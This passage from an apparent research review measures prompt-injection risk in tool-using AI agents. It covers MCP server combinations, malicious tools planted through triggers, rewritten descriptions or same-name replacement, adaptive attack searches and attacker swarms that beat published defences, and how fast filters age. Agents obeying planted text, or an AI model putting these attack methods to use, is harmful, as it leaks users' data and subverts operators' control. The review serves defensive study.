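These percentages are often misread. The 92% figure for ten servers is the chance that a risky combination is present, not the chance that it will be exploited. VentureBeat reported it as "a 92% probability of exploitation", and Pynt invited the mistake by calling the figure "exploitation risk" in its own summary. The growth also slows as servers are added: the second server adds 27 percentage points, while the sixth to tenth together add 21. VentureBeat was therefore also wrong to say that the threat "compounds exponentially".

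For an attack to succeed, an attacker also has to place text where the agent will read it, the model has to follow it, and the other guardrails have to fail. Suppose the chances of these for one task are 10%, 5% and 50%. The chance of a successful attack on that task would be 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.2%. These three percentages are invented. Pynt did not measure any of them across its 281 setups, although it demonstrated attacks on a few of the setups.

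The formula also assumes that people choose servers at random. People actually choose servers to do a job, and most useful jobs involve reading something and then acting on it, so real sets of servers may contain the risky combination more often than random ones. A company that connects its agent only to internal databases would have it less often.

Definitions matter even more. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, which also scanned 1,360 servers, found that 128 brought in outside content, 155 had access to private data and 96 could send data out. The same kind of calculation gives about a 1% chance that three random servers together have all three capabilities, and a 21% chance for ten. The scan probably missed some tools, because it counted only those that worked when the researchers ran them, and they could not get some servers to run. Pynt sells a product for finding risky combinations, so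 it had a commercial reason to define risk broadly. Neither 21% nor 92% is a good estimate for any particular agent, whose operator can check which tools it has.

### What users add

For simplicity, Manadhata and Wing's model has only one user, who represents the attacker, so a product could grow from ten customers to a million without any change in its measured attack surface. The model therefore leaves out much of how users affect an agent's security, which they can do in four different roles.

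Some users are attackers. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) sorts the adversaries of AI agents into five classes: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent reads, suppliers of its components, insiders, and compromised outside services. Anyone who can open an account may belong to the first class and can try a jailbreak. More accounts therefore mean more attempts on existing paths, though they don't create new kinds of path.

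Users are also targets. Each brings a mailbox, files and permissions, so the 60 paths in the example exist once for every user. An attacker can send the same malicious email to all of them. If it works on 0.5% of 10,000 users, it will have 50 victims. A larger user base makes the same attack more profitable and may attract attackers who would have ignored a smaller one.

Many users configure the agent as well. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. About 60% were general-purpose, typically chatbots that let users connect any servers they like. With ten optional servers there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, and each further server doubles the number, so a developer can't test them all. Only 37.2% of the applications had a step requiring users to approve a tool call before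 it ran. In 20%, users could neither approve calls nor restrict which tools were active. These figures describe features in the code, and some users will have switched the approval step off. Two people with the same application can therefore have very different attack surfaces, and a fix tested on one setup may not protect the other.

Lastly, users add to what the agent reads, for example through a memory that a team shares. With m users, there are m(m − 1) ways for one person's text to reach someone else, which is 90 for a team of ten and 9,900 for a department of a hundred.

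Data can leak through shared memory even if no member plants anything malicious in it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that shared memory without enforced limits can carry one user's private facts where they do not belong. Better design can prevent much of this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which data leaked because a search covered everyone's entries. Dividing the memory by user, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership before the model saw the results each blocked the leak. Giving every user a separate store removes the 9,900 routes through memory, but it also removes the benefit of sharing, and most teams will want to keep some of that benefit.

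### Repeated tries

More users and longer use both give attackers more tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The term (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that every try fails. If p is 0.5%, about the success rate per attempt against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 1,000. The attacker's chance passes 50% at 139 tries.

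These results depend on every attempt having the same independent chance of success, which is rarely true. A model that rejects an email will probably reject an identical copy, so sending a thousand copies may be little more likely to succeed than sending one.

Some targets are also easier to attack than others. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success on 1% of an agent's tasks and no chance on the other 99%. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but after 1,000 tries at each task the attacker will have broken only 1% of them, not the 99% the formula predicts. A report that gave only the average rate per attempt would look the same as if every task had a 0.5% chance. For any given average, differences between targets reduce the share that attackers can expect to break by repeated tries.

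Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on jailbreaks of leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, repeated tries worked as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few very hard requests still failed after many tries. Once most requests had succeeded, the share still failing after k tries was roughly a × k⁻ᵇ, where a and b depend on the model. If b is 0.3, an attacker needs ten times as many tries to halve that share. One small Llama model was an exception because none of the requests were very hard to get past it, and all of them succeeded.

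*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the exact form of this curve. In tests on five small open models, b changed as the number of tries grew. Biroli's model, fitted on at most 100 tries, predicted the results of 10,000. It implies that b rises slowly, so anyone who measured b over a few hundred tries and treated it as constant would overestimate how many requests survive a long attack. Both papers study jailbreaks that use random variations of a request. The statistics should also apply to prompt injection when an attacker varies the text at random, but not when the attacker learns from each failure.

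An attacker who learns will do better than the formula predicts, because p rises with each try. The defender can lower the attacker's chances by reacting. If the operator blocks an account after 20 failed attempts, an attacker with a p of 0.5% has less than a 10% chance of success before losing the account. Fifty accounts would bring the total back to 1,000 tries, so the limit's value depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

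When one attacker targets many users, the attempts are linked because everyone's agent runs on the same model. In the earlier example, a malicious email with a 0.5% success rate and 10,000 recipients has 50 victims on average, however closely the outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, nearly every mailing would have around 50 victims, and the operator could learn from a steady stream of small incidents. If they were perfectly linked, 199 out of 200 mailings would have no victims and the remaining one would compromise all 10,000 recipients. The defences would then seem to be working perfectly until that mailing arrived.

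## Experiments: what happens when tools are added or tampered with

Counting attack paths shows where an attack could happen, but not how often it would work. To measure this, researchers have given test agents more tools or servers, or corrupted a tool and recorded what the agent did with it. Their results seem to disagree. Attacks succeeded much more often with more servers in one experiment and slightly more often in another. In a third, no attacks succeeded once the agent had 20 tools.

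### One compromised server among several

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, gave an attacker control of one MCP server and varied the number of servers the agent used. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the compromised server was the only one, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, so the specific rates are out of date.

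An attacker in this position can put instructions in the compromised server's replies that make the agent use tools on the other servers, so every extra server gives the attacker another target. The figures fit this explanation quite well. With each added server, the share of attacks that failed fell by about a fifth, as it would if the server gave the attacker one more independent chance of about 20%. This is only an inference from four averages, and extra servers also lengthen the model's input, which may have its own effect. But when Maloyan and Namiot stopped data from passing between servers, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 94.2% to 61.8%.

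Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *MCP-SafetyBench*. They built 245 test cases on real MCP servers, and each case combined an ordinary task with one attack. In the 53 financial analysis cases, attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded 23 times with two servers (43.40%), 24 times with three (45.28%) and 25 times with four (47.17%). Each extra server added one success, which could easily be chance. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks as it gained servers, so some of the extra successful attacks may have occurred because it became better at carrying out any instruction, including the attacker's.

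### An attack that stopped working

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that an agent calls when it encounters a trigger. In one version, the attacker publishes a tool described as repairing garbled text, then plants a garbled string on a page the agent is likely to read, such as a Wikipedia article. Software chooses the string piece by piece so that the model begins its reasoning with "Given the DecodingError" and then calls the repair tool. The tool's own code does the harm, so the model's judgement hardly matters after the call. In one demonstration, the tool deleted a file.

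To test whether the number of tools mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned an attack for an agent with three tools and used it unchanged on agents with more. They then retuned it with larger tool sets. The agents used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to do a research task with Wikipedia. Each setting had six trials, one for each point in the task where the trigger could appear.

| Tools available | Successes when tuned for 3 tools | Successes when tuned for larger sets |
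|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The last column suggests that a large collection of tools mostly protects an agent against attackers who prepared for a smaller one, though the middle column alone could make the protection look broader. Tuning the original attack for this task took two and a half to three hours on a single graphics processor. Tuning for 20 tools might take longer, and the attacker would need a rough idea of which tools the agent has, but neither seems a serious obstacle.

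With only six trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%, so the apparent decline in the last column may be chance. The gap between zero and four successes at 20 tools is harder to explain that way.

An operator who added 17 tools to an agent and then replayed the old attack as a regression test would see it fail six times out of six and might think the agent had become safer.

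A similar problem affects long tasks. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an agent running GPT-4o-mini obeyed planted text in 12 of 20 trials when it came with the first tool result, in 4 of 20 with the second and in 2 of 20 with the third. It never obeyed text in the fourth or fifth result, but it may seldom have got that far, because its usual sequence of calls was shorter. If later documents are less dangerous, counting every pair of a document and a later action overstates the risk of a long task. But the decline may again come from using a fixed text. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a hand-written trigger quickly lost its effect on most models as the task went on, while the tuned one worked about as well late in the task as early.

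### Getting a malicious tool chosen

Researchers have found malicious tools in public registries, and users have few checks to stop them. Maloyan and Namiot looked at 127 guides to installing MCP servers and found that 73% included instructions to run code straight from GitHub without verifying it. But once installed, a malicious tool usually does nothing until the agent calls it, and the agent may have a better tool for the job.

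*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often an agent chooses a tool after an attacker rewrites its name and description. The agent was given ten tasks, such as checking an email address or forecasting the weather, with five suitable tools for each. Without tampering, it chose a given tool about 20% of the time, as expected with five options. The language model running the agent then also acted as the attacker, revising one tool's name and description over ten rounds based on how often the agent had picked it. The average selection rate rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek's chat model, 48.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. These models have since been replaced.

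The attacker did better with more information about the competing tools. On DeepSeek, the manipulated tool reached about 73% when the attacker could see only its own tool, and 81.6% when it could see all five. When the attacker knew only how often the agent used the tool, the tool still reached about 60%. Hiding the other tools from attackers would therefore help only a little. Rewriting every description in neutral language helped more, reducing the rate from 81.6% to 48.6%, but an attacker who practised against this defence raised it to 59.7%.

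The agent always had five tools to choose from, so the experiment can't show what happens as an operator installs more. If 20 tools could do the job equally well, each would get about 5% of the calls without tampering, compared with about 20% for five tools, so an attacker would start from a lower share.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence that competition of this kind reduces an attack's success. They made 405 attack tools by altering real ones and combined them into 2,000 tests of 12 attack types, which they ran on ten models. The average success rate was 40.35%, ranging from 19.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The 405 tools were never all installed together, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of a large tool set. But it tests some attacks both with and without a legitimate tool that the model could choose instead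 of the malicious one.

In one such attack, a malicious tool requests information it doesn't need. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time when the agent had no alternative and 42.5% when it could choose a legitimate version of the tool, even though the malicious one was described as the best in the world. For tools whose replies were disguised as user messages, adding a legitimate alternative lowered the success rate from 45.7% to 32.4%. A legitimate tool that does the same job therefore seems to draw some calls away from the malicious one, though an unrelated tool might not.

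### Adding, describing and replacing tools on a web page

WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. Web pages often load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and these scripts could register tools too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a malicious script could do to agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four tasks ranged from searching a knowledge base to updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

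Adding a malicious tool with a neutral name and description never led to a successful attack on any of the three models. When the description told the agent always to call the tool before some legitimate step, the attack worked 59% of the time. Replacing a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name worked 94% to 100% of the time. The number of tools therefore mattered less than whether the agent had a reason to use the malicious one.

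Newer models were somewhat less vulnerable to the misleading description, which had worked 74% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but replacing a tool still almost always succeeded. A model has little chance of detecting that someone has swapped the code behind a familiar name. The software that registers tools can detect it, and when Lee and colleagues made that software reject a second tool with the same name from a different source, the replacements stopped working. For misleading descriptions, they limited what data a third-party tool could receive. The agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

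These rates depend on small details. Attacks that labelled the malicious tool as read-only succeeded 87% of the time in one set of tests and 6% in another, where the tool had a different name and description. Lee and colleagues used a substitute for Chrome's own version of WebMCP, so results in real browsers may differ.

### What a tampered tool can do once the agent trusts it

A model that resists planted instructions may still be vulnerable to a malicious tool. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 obeyed tool replies disguised as user messages only 0.33% of the time, but it filled in an unnecessary field on a tool's input form 98.75% of the time. Their example field requests only the model's name, which is fairly harmless, but a malicious tool could request a customer's address in the same way, and the request would look like part of the task.

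An attack through a tool's reply can succeed while the agent still finishes its task, so the user may see nothing wrong. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, inserted attacks into tool replies and measured how often the agent still completed its task. With GPT-4o, attempts to steal the user's information succeeded 86% of the time, yet task completion fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%. Attempts to replace the user's instructions succeeded only 26% of the time but reduced completion from 78.2% to 49.4%. Larger models did not always do better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, resisted information theft and attempts to replace instructions better than the 8-billion version, but was more likely to insert the attacker's text into its answer.

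Honest mistakes by a tool's maker also matter, though less. When Xiong and colleagues removed the tools' documentation, completion rates dropped from 64.9% to 62.4% for GPT-4o and from 62.0% to 56.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### More routes, but not always better attacks

The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because other tools affect the attacks differently. In *Breaking the Protocol*, the attacker targeted the other servers, so adding servers created more chances to do damage. SEAL's malicious tool does damage without relying on other tools, so adding them can only make the agent less likely to call it.

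Manadhata and Wing's theorem still holds for an agent, but it covers only potential attacks. An unused new feature in ordinary software usually has no effect on whether an old exploit works, but an agent's model reads the new tool's description, which can make an old attack fail or possibly help it. The number of attack routes can therefore grow while the success rate of any one attack stays the same or falls. None of these experiments justifies reading Pynt's 92% for ten servers as a success rate.

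Attacks on an agent can succeed less often and still do more harm. Suppose attackers send an agent 1,000 malicious emails a year, 2% of them work, and each success costs the company $100. The expected annual loss is $2,000. The company then adds a payment tool, and the longer list of tools halves the success rate to 1%, but each success now costs $5,000. A security test that measured only the success rate would show an improvement, even though the expected loss has risen to $50,000. The loss would rise further if the chance of stealing money attracted more attackers.

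### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding tools. To do that, researchers would have to change only the tool set and keep the model, the users' tasks and the attacker's effort the same. They could start with three tools, then add more to reach 10, 30 and 100.

Researchers would need to vary the kind of tool separately. Adding harmless tools unrelated to the task would show whether a long list is itself distracting. Duplicates of existing tools would show the effect of competition, and tools that read outside content or act on the world would add new attack paths. At each list size, researchers would try the original attack unchanged, then a new one from an automated attacker with a fixed budget, such as 64 tries per scenario. Without the second attack, they could repeat the mistake of treating an outdated attack's failure as evidence of a safer agent.

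Researchers would also need to score the attacks in two ways. If the attacker's goal is always to steal the same document, a higher success rate means the agent has become easier to manipulate. If any harmful action counts, the rate may rise simply because the agent can do more kinds of harm. Researchers should also record how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, since an agent confused by 100 tools will also be bad at following an attacker's instructions.

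The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 scenarios for each tool set, or fewer if they reused the same scenarios for every tool set. Zong and colleagues had 53 scenarios, and Zhou and colleagues had six trials of one task. The same design would work for documents or memory entries if researchers varied the number of those and kept the tools the same.

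## Experiments: fixed defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a new defence against a collection of known attacks, and many report an attack success rate close to zero. That result doesn't show whether the defence stops prompt injection in general or only the attacks in the collection, so researchers test it with adaptive attacks.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt. Three added wording or markers to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the text from a tool. Three retrained the model on examples of attacks, four were separate filters, and two relied on a secret that the attacker presumably would not know.

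The researchers used an automated search against most of the defences meant for agents. In each round, a language model proposed new versions of the planted text, software tried them on the defended agent, and a second model rated from 1 to 10 how close each came to succeeding. Later rounds built on the more promising versions. The 80 test scenarios came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks with its own fixed attacks.

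Those fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt-based defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in data. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search reached 96%. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the most resistant, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

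Keeping the defence's design secret helped only a little. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacking model had a full description.

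All 12 defences were presumably as breakable when they were published as when Nasr and colleagues tested them, and the low success rates only reflected how little anyone had tried. How soon a defence fails in use therefore depends on how many capable attackers target it and how much they can learn from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues made generous assumptions about both. They gave the search plenty of computing power and, when it attacked a filter, gave it the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who plants an email in a stranger's inbox rarely gets such useful feedback.

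People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a smaller set of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the search succeeded in 69% and the people together in 100%. This compares one program with a crowd, so it does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

### When only the attacker improves

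A year later, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single search with a swarm of AI agents. For each of their 100 scenarios, eight teams of two agents tried to write planted text that would make another model call an unrelated tool. The agents could post notes for each other and look up the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 tries, so each scenario faced at most 320 attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the defending model called the targeted tool with almost exactly the intended arguments.

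The table gives the attack resistance rate as a percentage, so higher numbers are better for the defender. Each row is a defending model and each column an attacking one. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Defending model | 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 tries | 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
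|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon matters most for upkeep. Argon resisted in every scenario against attackers running on any of the three Flash models. When the same defender faced attackers running on Argon, its resistance fell to 87%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, upgrading the attackers from 3.8 Flash to Argon cut resistance from 73% to 34%. A defence can therefore become much less effective when someone releases a better model, even if the operator has changed nothing and no one has studied that defence in particular.

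The loss also came suddenly. Moving from 3.6 to 3.8 Flash attackers made little difference to most defenders, and some of the small differences are probably noise. The pairing of 3.8 Flash attackers with a 3.6 Flash defender appears twice in the paper, with resistance of 11% and 17%. An operator who repeated the test with each new Flash model would have seen Argon score 100% three times in a row, and might have concluded that it needed no further work.

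The strongest attacker in the study is one of Google's own models. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 attacked Argon, each broke only about 3% of the scenarios, and DeepSeek broke none. These three are open-weight models, which criminals can run without any company watching, so their weak results give defenders some time. That time will run out when an open-weight model can attack as well as Argon does now.

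Extra tries helped the attackers more than the formula for repeated tries predicts, probably because the attackers were learning from their failures. In the first 150 tries, Argon broke 13 of the 100 scenarios defended by its own model. In the next 170, it broke 21 of the remaining 87. Resistance was 66% after 320 tries and would probably fall further with more.

Attackers also gain from remembering what worked. In another test, Argon agents attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, and it held out for 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. When the agents could save a description of each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios, that share fell to 5%, though neither model had changed. Real attackers who share their methods could cause a similar decline, and operators would have no new model release as a warning.

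Attackers also did better when they could read the defender's private reasoning. Argon's resistance to 3.8 Flash attackers fell from 100% to 92%. OpenAI has the same advantage over outsiders when it attacks its own agent.

The study probably makes agents look easier to attack than they are in practice. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters and other defences that Google places outside its models. The unwanted tool calls were also harmless, which made them harder to recognise as attacks. And the attackers could see how the defender responded to each of up to 320 attempts at the same task, which few outsiders could do without the operator noticing.

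In one smaller test with Google's outside defences on, attackers running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios defended by Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 tries at each. In the main scenarios, with the outside defences off and 150 tries, GLM-5.3 had broken nearly 90% against the same defending model. The outside defences may explain part of the gap, but the goals, scenarios and number of tries also differed.

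### Are the models becoming robust?

The same results also support the view that upkeep will shrink. Against Argon as the attacker, resistance within 150 tries was 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 87% for Argon. When each Gemini model faced attackers using the same model, resistance was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. These results suggest that defenders would have become more resistant overall even if attackers had always had equally good models, though most of the gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

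The fixed attacks in AgentDojo and similar older benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues. They add that human red teaming is now close to saturation, meaning that scores have almost no room left to improve. As evidence, they report that attacks reused from the public competition described in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) now succeed less than 1% of the time on some leading models. Anthropic likewise calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

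The best models were much weaker only a year ago. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks broke Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Success rates against rival models were as high as 92%. (If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figures would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, so some of the test cases must have been much harder to break than others.)

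A fall to less than 1% would leave developers with far fewer successful attacks to repair. But the competition attacks are old, so the fall would be evidence only that developers have dealt with attacks already in circulation. To learn whether human red teaming is close to saturation, researchers would have to give skilled people time to attack the new models.

*BrowseSafe++* tested seven agents and found that replayed and adapted attacks still give very different results on recent models. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for jailbreaks, in tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, but the strongest adaptive search still jailbroke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

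An attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.6% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 7.9% when they had to change something in its surroundings, such as a file or a message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. For the other five agents, more than half of the attacks that had to change something in the surroundings succeeded. The two newer models may therefore better suit an operator who mainly fears unwanted actions than one whose users rely on an agent for accurate summaries.

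### Slowing an attacker down

A filter that can't stop an adaptive attacker may still be worth having if it slows the attack. *BrowseSafe++* tested this by giving 1,024 tasks to an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without a small filter that the researchers had trained. The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original attacks. It was less effective against adapted attacks, especially when the attacker had many tries.

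| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success within 8 tries | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 tries | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average tries (a failed attack counts as 64) | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The extra tries give an operator who monitors failed attacks more time to notice a pattern and respond. Without monitoring, the attacker just needs a little more computing. The filter also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, which makes it less useful to honest users.

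PIGuard, the most resistant filter in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, was much more disruptive in *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates adaptive attacks for AgentDojo tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent's model, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack had without a filter.

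Users can unknowingly help attackers by giving vague instructions. In the same study's banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% when the user specified everything. This makes sense, because an agent told to do whatever a document requires has good reason to follow instructions in the document. A defence that works when users give precise instructions may therefore fail once they trust the agent enough to give vague ones.

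Operators often combine filters, hoping that one will catch attacks that another misses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) provides some support for this, though with only 20 attacks in each test. One filter caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none afterwards. Another went from catching all 20 to catching none, but a full set of filters caught all 20 of the attacks that had beaten it. However, the attacker had adapted those attacks only to that filter. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to several guardrails at once, they got past the combination too. They still recommend filters as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

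Rules enforced by ordinary code might resist adaptive attackers better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat it did no better, at 2.6%. But this was a single hand-written attack on one weak model. The paper warns that the attack may not have been strong enough to reveal much. A search with hundreds of attempts per scenario would be a fairer test.

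### How fast a filter ages

All these experiments compress years of possible attacks into a few hours of computing, so they can't show how quickly a filter becomes less effective in ordinary use. Measuring that requires dated attacks. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests to chatbots from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month's data and ran it unchanged on the rest.

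The share of jailbreaks that the filter missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. At 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, a service would have missed 2 a day at the start and 55 by the end. Whether that is a fast decline depends on how much harm a missed attack does. Many operators would be satisfied with a filter that still caught more than 94% of attempts, even though the share it missed had grown more than 25-fold.

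Regular retraining removed almost all of the decay. Each week, the current filter labelled that week's requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and Piet and colleagues trained a new filter on all the labels so far. Over the whole period, the retrained filter missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the unchanged one, and raised false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary requests. Having people label every request gave no better result. After the first month, this upkeep needed computing time but hardly any human work.

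The savings depended on how much labelled data the filter started with. With a month of human-labelled examples, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. With only one week of examples, and false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary requests, the filter missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when Piet and colleagues retrained it weekly and 4.4% when they retrained it monthly. Retraining every two months was no better than never retraining, at 4.5%. To save computing, they also tried retraining on only the half of the data that the filter was least sure about, but this was no better than never retraining either.

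These results probably describe the easiest case for a defender, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or did not try to beat it. The researchers also had no access to real traffic from a large provider. They sampled about 3,000 of their jailbreaks from 76 prompts on a public website, weighting each day's sample by how many votes the prompts had or were gaining. The measured decay therefore depends partly on their model of how people choose jailbreaks. The prompts were also written by hand for chatbots in 2023, and planted text aimed at agents may change faster or slower.

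The retrained filter failed when the attacks changed suddenly. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods that were absent from their data, and the filter caught only 10% and 14%, respectively, of the attacks that produced harmful answers. Retraining on its own labels could make this worse, because the filter would label the attacks it missed as harmless and then learn from those labels. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% by testing whether suspicious prompts also made the model answer other harmful requests. It was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new kinds of attack.

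Operators can't rely on a developer's published score to reveal any of this. Developers often test a filter on examples held back from the collection they trained it on. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which such tests overstated filters' performance and several filters already in use failed on prompt injections hidden in documents. Munirathinam tested a filter that looks for changes in writing style. It got a perfect score on a set of artificial attacks made for the project, but caught none of the attacks in a new set of 50 documents.

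The best dated evidence on prompt injection comes from *BrowseSafe++*, which collected attacks from pages that a commercial browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. It classified each attack by its technique, its place on the page and its goal, and counted the new combinations. By the end of 2025 it had found 481. The first three quarters of 2026 added 42, 72 and 19 more, so a test set fixed at the end of 2025 would have lacked more than a fifth of the final total of 614.

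New combinations have also become rarer. In the last quarter of 2025, about one in 48 distinct attacks brought a new combination, compared with one in 100 in the first half of 2026 and one in 200 in the third quarter. If this continues, developers may need to update their test sets less often. But the researchers mostly found the attacks with a filter and a list of suspicious phrases, so they could have missed any technique that neither detected. A new combination also doesn't necessarily get past a filter. Because the attacks are dated, researchers could run the same test as Piet and colleagues, training on one period and testing on the next.

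Research on malware detection, where engineers have dealt with ageing and evasion for much longer, suggests that keeping a filter current and hardening it against attackers are separate tasks. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared ways of maintaining malware detectors as programs changed. Regularly retraining them on new samples gave the best detection over time, with a score of 49.8, but attackers who knew the detector's inner workings and disguised their malware still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training on disguised malware cut the attackers' success to almost nothing but left the detectors poor at recognising new programs, with a score of 29.5. When the researchers simply combined the two methods, attackers succeeded 19.4% of the time. The researchers got both benefits only when they repeated the training on disguised malware with each update, which gave a detection score of 49.0 and an attack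 success rate of 0.6%.

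## Experiments: whether repeated red teaming and retraining pay off

Developers who expect new attacks can search for them first and retrain the model on the ones that work, which is called adversarial training. Published results leave little doubt that this makes models harder to hijack, but how long the improvement lasts is much less clear. Nearly all the figures come from the people who built the defence.

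### One repair at OpenAI

OpenAI described its repair cycle for the Atlas browser agent in December 2025. The attacker is a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacker sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the planted text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on an attack.

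When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated model against it, giving priority to attacks that succeed against the current model. Engineers also search the records for weaknesses outside the model and may then change the monitoring, the model's safety instructions or other safeguards. The company releases the result, and the attacker targets the new version. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate that technique and put it through the same cycle.

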